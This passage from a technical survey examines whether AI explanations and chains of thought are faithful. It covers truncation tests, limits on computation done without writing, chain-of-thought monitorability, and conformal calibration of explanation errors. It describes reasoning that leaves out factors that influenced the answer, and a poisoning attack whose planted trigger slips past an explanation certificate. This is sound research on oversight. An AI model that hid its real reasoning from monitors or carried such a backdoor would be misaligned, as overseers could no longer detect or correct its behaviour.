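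If the condition holds, the model needed the text to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the text is faithful, and that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. For example, a model could work out 2 + 2 internally and then accurately describe how it did so. The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness, and is useful only if texts the model needs are faithful more often than texts it doesn't need.

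### The tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question and truncated each one after every sentence in turn. The last column of the table shows roughly how often a truncated chain led to a different answer from the full one, averaged over the cut points.

| Questions | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Answers changed by cutting |
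|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On easy science questions, the written reasoning made almost no difference. On logic questions, it barely improved accuracy but often changed the answer. This could happen if, out of 100 questions, the reasoning corrected 20 answers and spoiled 19. The gain in accuracy on a set of questions therefore doesn't show how often the model relied on its written reasoning, so each question has to be tested separately.

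A text might also help only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found that the dots didn't improve accuracy, so the content seemed to matter. This result may not hold for every model, since later studies found that filler could reproduce some of the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording but, as with the autoencoders' descriptions, doesn't exclude a code based on meaning.

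Larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks, and models relied on it less for easier addition problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends more on its written reasoning when it is less able to answer without it. The condition is based on this idea.

### What a needed text can leave out

Another experiment from 2023 showed that a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how Turpin and others constructed sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the model's answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned it. *Unreliable narrators*, by the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and others tested reasoning models by inserting small hints into the prompt.

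Such omissions can occur even when the model needs every step it writes. Suppose a bank's language model has to work out whether an applicant can afford a loan. It can't do the arithmetic without writing it down, so deleting the text ruins the answer and altering a figure changes it. But the applicant's postcode influences which of her expenses the model counts. The model writes a correct calculation and uses it, but never mentions the postcode. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes this kind of influence, in which unstated information affects choices during the reasoning, which still sounds plausible.

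The condition does not detect the postcode's influence because it concerns the question as a whole. A model that has to write out the arithmetic can still give weight to a postcode without mentioning it. Likewise, a hint that an expert favours option A can affect the answer without any written steps, whereas a hint that the model must decode in several steps may have to appear in the text. For a user worried about one factor, the relevant question is therefore whether the model could have used that factor without writing about it.

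*Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and others at Google DeepMind found a chain of thought to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In a student report on science questions, Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger also found large failures of faithfulness with simple wrong hints. These results give some support to the condition as a predictor, but they describe groups of cases and don't give an error rate for a single text.

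*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that omitting a hint doesn't make a text unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step narrative. The objection is right if the text is only a claim that the model took the listed steps. Such a text can be sound without being complete, though the missing postcode would still mislead the applicant.

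### How much a model can compute without writing

Researchers have also tried to prove that some problems require written steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in one pass information can move only from each layer to the next. To carry out more dependent steps than its layers allow, the model must write something down and read it back.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. The paper proves that a model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling when its reasoning is replaced with something that doesn't depend on what it wrote, such as filler. The theorem applies to every transformer, however it was trained, so it avoids the worry that a model fails without its reasoning only because the replacement is unfamiliar.

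One test problem from He and colleagues is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60. The model must state which single rearrangement has the same effect as the whole sequence, and it can work this out by writing the running result after every step. He and colleagues infer from a result by Miles and Viola that a model that doesn't write out the steps can do no better than guessing, or 1 in 60, on long enough sequences. Small transformers that wrote out the steps solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps.

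However, the theorem cannot show that the text was needed for a particular input, because a ceiling is an average over many inputs. For any one question, a trivial circuit can ignore the input and always output the right answer, so no bound on depth can show that the question is impossible to answer without writing. He and colleagues also don't know the ceilings for ordinary mathematics problems. For those problems, they only measured the effect of erasing the text, which lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

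Their results also show that a text can be necessary without closely resembling an argument. Shuffling its sentences did not hurt performance, but shuffling its individual tokens hurt as much as erasing the whole text. The final pass could evidently find the answer with the sentences out of order, although the model may have needed their order while writing them. He and colleagues state that none of their theorems requires the text to be faithful or readable.

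A second approach measures the model instead of the task. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the elementary operations in the longest chain that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

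For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reading a text of $T$ tokens, they calculate an upper limit of

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

This comes to 11,662 steps at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt hardly raises the limit on what the model can compute before it writes the next token. If a problem required a million dependent steps, most of the work would have to pass through written tokens. But nobody knows how many steps a typical loan decision or diagnosis requires. If it requires fewer than 11,662, the limit doesn't rule out the model having done all the work without writing.

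The result also depends on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma writes by revising a block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate results are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule to settle such cases before training begins. Roughly, a token counts as readable if the model first learned it by imitating material that people can understand, and its developers haven't since turned it into a code for something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. A low depth under this rule therefore limits how much the model can compute between tokens, but it doesn't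 guarantee that anyone can understand the tokens.

### Detecting unfaithful texts one at a time

The tests described so far measure whether the model used its text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, compare methods for judging whether a particular text is faithful, which is what a user wants to know. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models answering questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each text as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

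The experts judged about a third of the texts unfaithful, including 23% of those that led to a correct answer. The most common sign was a skipped step. Shen and colleagues then scored eleven detectors by F1, which is out of 100 and is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful texts and raises few false alarms. The table shows the scores of four of the detectors, averaged over the four kinds of question.

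| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Cutting the text short | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Adding a mistake | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| A language model judging the whole text | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

For two of the models, the truncation test was hardly better than guessing. The language model did best, but it did much worse on texts from the two stronger models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing explanations, which makes unfaithful ones harder to detect.

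The benchmark doesn't show that truncation fails. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning, so their experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against human judgments of quality applies here. The language model judged the same text as the experts, so it may have scored well because it shared their criteria. The truncation test measures the text's effect on the answer, and where its results differ from the experts' judgments, the benchmark can't show which is right.

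The labels also suggest that hard questions don't always produce faithful reasoning. On the logic questions, the experts judged 18% of texts unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones, often because the model skipped steps or contradicted itself. Some of these problems may have been too hard for the models even with writing, so they wouldn't meet the condition. Difficulty alone is a poor substitute for testing whether the model fails without its text and succeeds with it.

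Shen and colleagues hope to compare their labels with evidence from inside the models. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) pursues a similar comparison, using circuits to look for mismatches between a model's internal computation and its written reasoning. Such a detector can be only as reliable as its circuits, and several different circuits may match the model equally well. Any detector also needs calibration on cases with known outcomes before users can interpret its score as a probability of error.

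### Why the condition has to be tested again

A question that one model can answer only with written reasoning may not require it from a successor. He and colleagues showed this in small transformers trained to solve the rearrangement problem without writing any text. The models succeeded on short sequences and failed on longer ones, but models with more layers failed only at greater lengths. A sequence just too long for a shallow model would therefore pass the test for that model but fail it for a deeper one.

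Current models can answer many questions without writing out their reasoning, including some that seem to require several steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses evidence that language models can combine two facts internally. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models that decide in a single pass. On questions classed as needing reasoning, models with 4 or 9 billion parameters were right 53–60% of the time, and those with 27 billion 62–70%. Some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, but the results suggest that we can't assume a model needs written reasoning just because a question belongs to a difficult category.

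Improvements in written reasoning do not always carry over to answering directly. *What Can't Jev Decide?* also compares two versions of a one-pass model, one of which was built on a model that had learned to reason before answering. That version did worse than the other on a set of test questions, apparently because it could use its reasoning skills only while generating text.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports accuracies of 68–95% on MMLU and ARC when models could write at most 32 tokens. This shows that long reasoning was often unnecessary, but 32 tokens still allow 32 forward passes. A developer who wants to know what a model can do without any reasoning text needs a stricter limit.

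Changes in design could shift the limit much further. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a width of $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the opaque serial depth as

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only about 5%. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and none that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000. But if the 60-layer model passed its internal state forward 1,000 times without converting it to text, its depth would be about 4.9 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, can also be made deeper. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a looped design made models better at combining two facts without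 written reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect important features of a model's behaviour from its reasoning and other output. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial".

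The cause is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, and that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that depth could still have doubled or tripled since OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor.

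Astra's lower monitorability means that a result from Sol shouldn't be assumed to hold for Astra without repeating the test, though it doesn't prove that Astra's reasoning is less faithful on any given question. Retesting matters most for tasks that stay equally hard while models improve. A bank's loan applications are probably no more complicated than last year's, so each new model may need its written reasoning for fewer of them.

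## Predicting faithfulness from measured cases

A detector's score or a p-value is hard to interpret until someone has compared it with how often the explanations were faithful. A developer can make that comparison by measuring faithfulness on a sample of inputs with a slow method, then looking for a quick signal that was good where the explanations were faithful. When the signal is poor on a new input, she withholds the explanation. She doesn't need to know why the model is easier to explain on some inputs than on others, and the approach works for a model of any size if she can run the slow method on the sample.

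### A quick explanation that sometimes fails

Exact Shapley values for 12 features take 4,096 ($2^{12}$) runs of the model. To avoid this, researchers train a second network, called an amortised explainer, to predict the Shapley values in one pass. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows an amortised explainer failing on a lukewarm pizza review that a language model classed as negative. The slow method attributed the negative label to "not amazing", while the amortised explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than".

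Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried two signals for detecting such failures. The first was how much an input's explanation varied across 20 training runs of the explainer, each from a different random starting point. The second was the explainer's squared error on the input, as predicted by another network they trained. They then set a threshold on separate data so that a chosen share of inputs would pass. The table shows the results when half of the inputs passed.

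| Task | Average error, all inputs | Average error, inputs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxicity of texts | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

On the two text tasks, selecting inputs by the second signal worked almost as well as selecting them with the errors known in advance. Selection helped much less on news articles.

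Inputs that fail still get an explanation, which combines the quick explanation with a slower estimate. The weights are those that worked best for inputs with similar signals. These combined explanations are more useful to a rejected applicant than none, but the developer would have to measure their error separately.

The signal only predicts how close an explanation is to the Shapley values. An applicant who knew her exact Shapley values would still not know whether a small raise would improve her score.

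### Choosing a method for each input

A developer could also try several methods on each input and keep the best explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, do this with six methods, including LIME, attention and Integrated Gradients. For each method, they mask the words it highlights in a text and measure how much the model's output changes. They keep the explanation whose words change the output most when masked. They use the same rule to choose how many words to highlight and whether the words must be next to each other.

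The table compares this procedure with the best fixed setting for each measure. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, chosen per input | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| News topics | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
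| Medical trials | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The gains in comprehensiveness were almost inevitable, because the procedure picks the words whose removal changes the output most. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and it fell on all four datasets, partly because the chosen explanations were usually shorter. But when Chrysostomou and Aletras fixed the length and varied only the method, sufficiency still fell on three of the four datasets for explanations whose words needn't be adjacent.

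The procedure is reasonable if the developer claims only that masking these words changes the output more than masking the other candidates would. To show that it selects explanations that are faithful in any broader sense, she needs a measure that she did not use to select them. She also needs a minimum standard, because the best of six explanations may still be unfaithful.

### What 300 successes prove

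Suppose the developer has fixed a signal, a threshold and a definition of failure, such as a squared error above 0.05. She draws inputs at random from the population she expects in use until 300 have passed the threshold, then measures the faithfulness of those 300 explanations. If none fails, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted explanations fail, because with a 1% failure rate the probability of seeing no failures would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 accepted inputs with no failures. The rejected inputs add little work because she only computes the quick signal for them.

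The calculation assumes that she chose the threshold before she saw these results. If she tried 20 thresholds and reported one that had no failures, the lack of failures might be luck. A simple correction for this would raise the number of successes required at a given threshold from 299 to 597. The cases must also be independent, so 300 sentences from ten documents would not be enough.

### Conformal calibration

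The developer may want to know how large an explanation's error could be, not only whether it exceeds a limit. Conformal calibration gives an upper bound on the error. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the method for predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, but the method can be adapted to explanations.

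Let $s(x)$ be the signal's prediction of the explanation's error on input $x$. The developer measures the actual error $e_i$ on $n$ new cases and calculates by how much each exceeds the prediction, $r_i = e_i - s(x_i)$. For a guarantee at level $1-\alpha$, she sorts these values and sets

$$q = \text{the } \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } r_1, \dots, r_n$$

She then claims that the error on a new input is at most $s(x) + q$. With 99 cases and a level of 95%, $q$ is the 95th smallest value. If the new case comes from the same population, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being at most $q$.

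This argument doesn't depend on how good the signal is. A poor signal makes $q$ large, so the bound is true but useless.

The 95% guarantee applies to all inputs, including those whose explanations the developer withholds. Suppose she shows only the 10% of explanations with the lowest bounds. The bound may fail on 5% of all inputs, and if every failure is among these, it fails for half of the explanations she shows. She can avoid this by setting the threshold on $s(x)$ before calibrating, then calibrating only on cases that pass it.

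### An average over inputs

Both calculations give an average over inputs like those in the sample. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Explanations can fail in the same way. If 1% of accepted loan applicants have credit records from abroad, the overall failure rate could be 1% even if every explanation given to that group is false. The bank's figure would be correct, but an applicant in that group would be wrong to rely on it.

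Ideally, a method would give a 95% guarantee at each particular input. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules out a useful guarantee of this kind if nothing is known about the population, because the intervals would need infinite average length at almost every input. The exceptions are inputs that have a positive probability of occurring again exactly, which the developer might have measured already.

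A similar argument applies to a check that either passes or rejects an explanation. Suppose the check is guaranteed, for any population and at almost any input, to pass a false explanation at most 5% of the time. Take one population in which every explanation is true, and a second that is identical except that explanations are false in a tiny region around an input $x$. If the region is small enough, the developer's sample will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so she cannot tell the two populations apart, and the check must pass $x$ about equally often in both. It can pass $x$ at most 5% of the time in the second population, so it must reject $x$ at least about 95% of the time in the first, even though every explanation there is true.

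Günther and colleagues used the same kind of tiny region to show that a gradient can be uninformative, and a similar remedy works here. The developer can rule out the second population if she knows that faithfulness changes slowly from one input to the next. Barber and colleagues note that smoothness assumptions make guarantees at each input possible as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions another option, a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees if the errors follow a mixture distribution. But the developer would have to justify any such assumption, and the measured cases alone cannot prove it.

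Some explanation methods, such as LIME, use random samples, so they may give a true explanation of an input on one run and a false one on the next. The developer might want to estimate how likely the method is to give a true explanation of each input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that this is difficult even if the estimates only have to be right on average over inputs. By Barber's formula, if the method succeeds 90% of the time on every input, 95% confidence intervals valid for every population must average at least 0.75 in length, on a scale from 0 to 1, however many cases the developer measures. If the method succeeds 99% of the time, the minimum falls to 0.10.

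The theorem assumes one measurement per input. A developer who cares about one input can run LIME on it many times and measure each explanation, but this takes the extra work that the quick signal was meant to avoid.

### What groups recover and what shift destroys

A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.5%, the rate in any such group is at most 5%, even if all the failures fall in that group. Barber and colleagues prove that if the groups can be chosen in any way, no method can do much better without further assumptions.

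The developer can do better by naming the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. A bank with 20 groups of applicants would need 6,000 measurements to cover 300 accepted cases in each. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% for each group, with 95% confidence for each limit separately. Each limit still applies to an average over the group, so a smaller, unnamed group within it could have a higher failure rate.

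She might prefer to define groups by similarity, so that each user's guarantee covers inputs close to that user's. Barber and colleagues show that the sample size needed depends on the VC dimension of the groups, which is the largest number of points that they can separate in every possible way. For balls in a space of $d$ features, it is $d+1$, or 785 for a digit image with 784 pixels. One of their theorems implies that, with 391 images or fewer, no guarantee for all balls above a given size can improve on the simple method. For balls that contain at least 10% of the population, their procedure needs far more than 7,850 images to come close to the best possible bounds of its kind.

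All these results require new inputs to come from the same population as the sample. Suppose explanations fail for every applicant of one kind and for no others, and that this kind makes up 1% of accepted cases this year and 20% next year. The failure rate then rises from 1% to 20%, with no change in the model or the signal. Calibrating separately for each group still works if only the proportions of the groups change, but it doesn't help if a new kind of applicant arrives or the bank retrains its model.

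Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured how such a shift affected predictions. They trained a classifier to predict which messages would be widely forwarded, using Telegram channels that report on the war in Ukraine. They calibrated its prediction sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it for 93% of messages in January but only 82% by May. Conformal bounds on explanations rely on the same assumption, so they could fail similarly.

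### Certifying explanations separately from predictions

Shakhovska and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that a deployed model should have two certificates, one for its predictions and one for its explanations. The explanation certificate would use conformal calibration to bound how faithful and stable the explanations are. They argue for it mainly with a "separation theorem" that two models can match on every measure of prediction while differing in how they reach their predictions.

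The proof constructs two classifiers. Let $f$ be a classifier that gives no weight to a feature $v$, and let $f'$ be the same classifier with a weight $W$ on $v$. If $v$ is 0 on all the inputs used for certification, the two models make identical predictions on them, so their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage are identical. But their gradients differ by $W$ in the direction of $v$. If $v$ becomes 1 in use, $f'$ may make mistakes that $f$ doesn't. In a synthetic example with a weight of 8, this reduced the accuracy from 0.82 to 0.41.

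The theorem is correct, but it is about what Shakhovska and colleagues call explanation fidelity, the similarity between a model's overall profile of feature weights and that of a reference model. This differs from faithfulness in the sense of whether an explanation is true of the model. In the example, $f'$ is a bad model, and its gradient correctly gives $v$ a weight of 8. The user would receive a true explanation, but that correct weight lowers the fidelity score.

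They also conclude that detecting such a fault requires access to the model's gradients, weights or activations. This follows only if the auditor sees nothing but predictions on the certification data. An auditor who can choose inputs, like the one Yadav and colleagues study, could set $v$ to 1 and see the prediction change. But she would have to think of trying $v$, which is hard if $v$ stands for a secret trigger phrase.

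In the Telegram experiments, the two certificates failed under different conditions. When Shakhovska and colleagues cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, the distance between the model's profile and the reference rose from 0.13 to 0.33, above their limit of 0.20, while coverage was still 0.91. The shift over time lowered coverage but barely changed the profile.

They also simulated an attacker who plants a rare cue in the training messages so that the model learns to treat it as a sign of popularity. At the highest dose, the model classed 88% of other messages as popular when the cue was added, compared with 28% without the attack. Accuracy on the validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89, and coverage stayed at its target. The distance between the profiles rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below the limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would also have passed the explanation certificate.

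When Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the attack on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trigger worked almost every time, but the explanation check missed it because none of its texts contained the trigger. They acknowledge this limit. The profiles also all combine many inputs or describe the model as a whole, so the experiments don't test whether the certificate could identify a false explanation of one input.

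### Can the measurements be trusted?

Calibration can be no more accurate than the measurements of faithfulness it uses. If the slow test detects only half of all failures and finds none among 300 accepted cases, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 2%, not 1%. The developer therefore needs to know how often the test is wrong.

Tests of faithfulness often disagree. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of a positive prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first on one test and last on another. Tests can legitimately disagree when they check different claims, but a test can also be a poor measure of the claim it is meant to check.

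To find out which tests are any good, Chan and colleagues define a test's diagnosticity. Given an explanation $u$ that is more faithful than another explanation $v$ of the same prediction, it is the probability that the test $F$ also prefers $u$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This requires pairs of explanations for which we know which one is more faithful. Each pair has one explanation from an established method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and one that gives every word a random score. The first is probably more faithful, since the random scores have no connection with the model. There are 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a smaller convolutional network. The table gives averages over the datasets.

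| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, smaller network | Runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with output while adding words | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with output while removing words | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the prediction changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
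| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8% | 10% | 1 |

The last test scores far below the 50% expected from guessing because removing one word rarely changes a prediction, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are relatively accurate and need few runs. But even these fail to prefer the established method's explanation in about a quarter of pairs, a high error rate for tests meant to supply the labels for calibration.

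Some of these apparent errors may be correct. Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair is in the wrong order with probability at most $\varepsilon$, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most about $\varepsilon$. They assume $\varepsilon$ is small but don't measure it. Madsen and colleagues found that one gradient-based method did worse than random on two of three datasets, so the assumption isn't always safe.

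True explanations are also easy to distinguish from random scores. A test could do this and still fail to distinguish a true explanation from one that is nearly right but misses a decisive word, which is what a developer needs it to do. She could make harder pairs by replacing the most important word in a good explanation with an irrelevant one, but she would first have to know which word was most important.

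### Models with known algorithms

For some models, researchers know the right explanation because they built the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that future work check faithfulness tests on linear regression, whose weights provide the explanation. The compiler Tracr turns short, human-written code into a transformer's weights, and the InterpBench collection contains transformers trained to follow known circuits. On such models, a developer can compare an explanation with the actual algorithm.

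This approach is good at exposing failures because one well-understood model can be enough to refute a general claim about a method. Slack and colleagues could count how often LIME explained their disguised classifiers wrongly because they had built the classifiers. Miller and colleagues used a hand-written transformer to show that the circuit a method finds can depend on the patch.

Success on built models is weaker evidence because ordinary trained networks come from a different population. If a quick signal identifies false explanations on 300 built models without a mistake, the 1% limit applies only to models built in the same way. Using it for trained networks is another case of distribution shift. A compiled model may use a separate component for each step, while neurons in trained language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, and several components may do the same job.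 A method that depends on clean separation could therefore work perfectly on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

One compromise is to plant a known cause in a model that is otherwise trained normally. Shakhovska and colleagues studied poisoned classifiers and knew which cue the attacker had added. If adding the cue to a message reverses the prediction, an explanation of the new prediction that omits the cue leaves out a decisive factor. A developer could use many such messages to measure how often a signal marks these incomplete explanations as faithful. The result would apply only to planted cues, which may be simpler and stronger than the patterns a model learns from ordinary data.

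Another option is to measure a narrower claim that can be settled on the trained model itself. For a small network, a verifier can prove or refute that a highlighted set of features is sufficient, and whenever it does, the label for that claim is certain. La Malfa and colleagues found that few of their high-precision anchors were provably sufficient, so a developer who labeled them by precision would have accepted nearly all of them, including most that the verifier would have rejected. A developer who labels cases with the verifier could then look for a quick signal that predicts its answer, and use that signal on new inputs without running the verifier each time.
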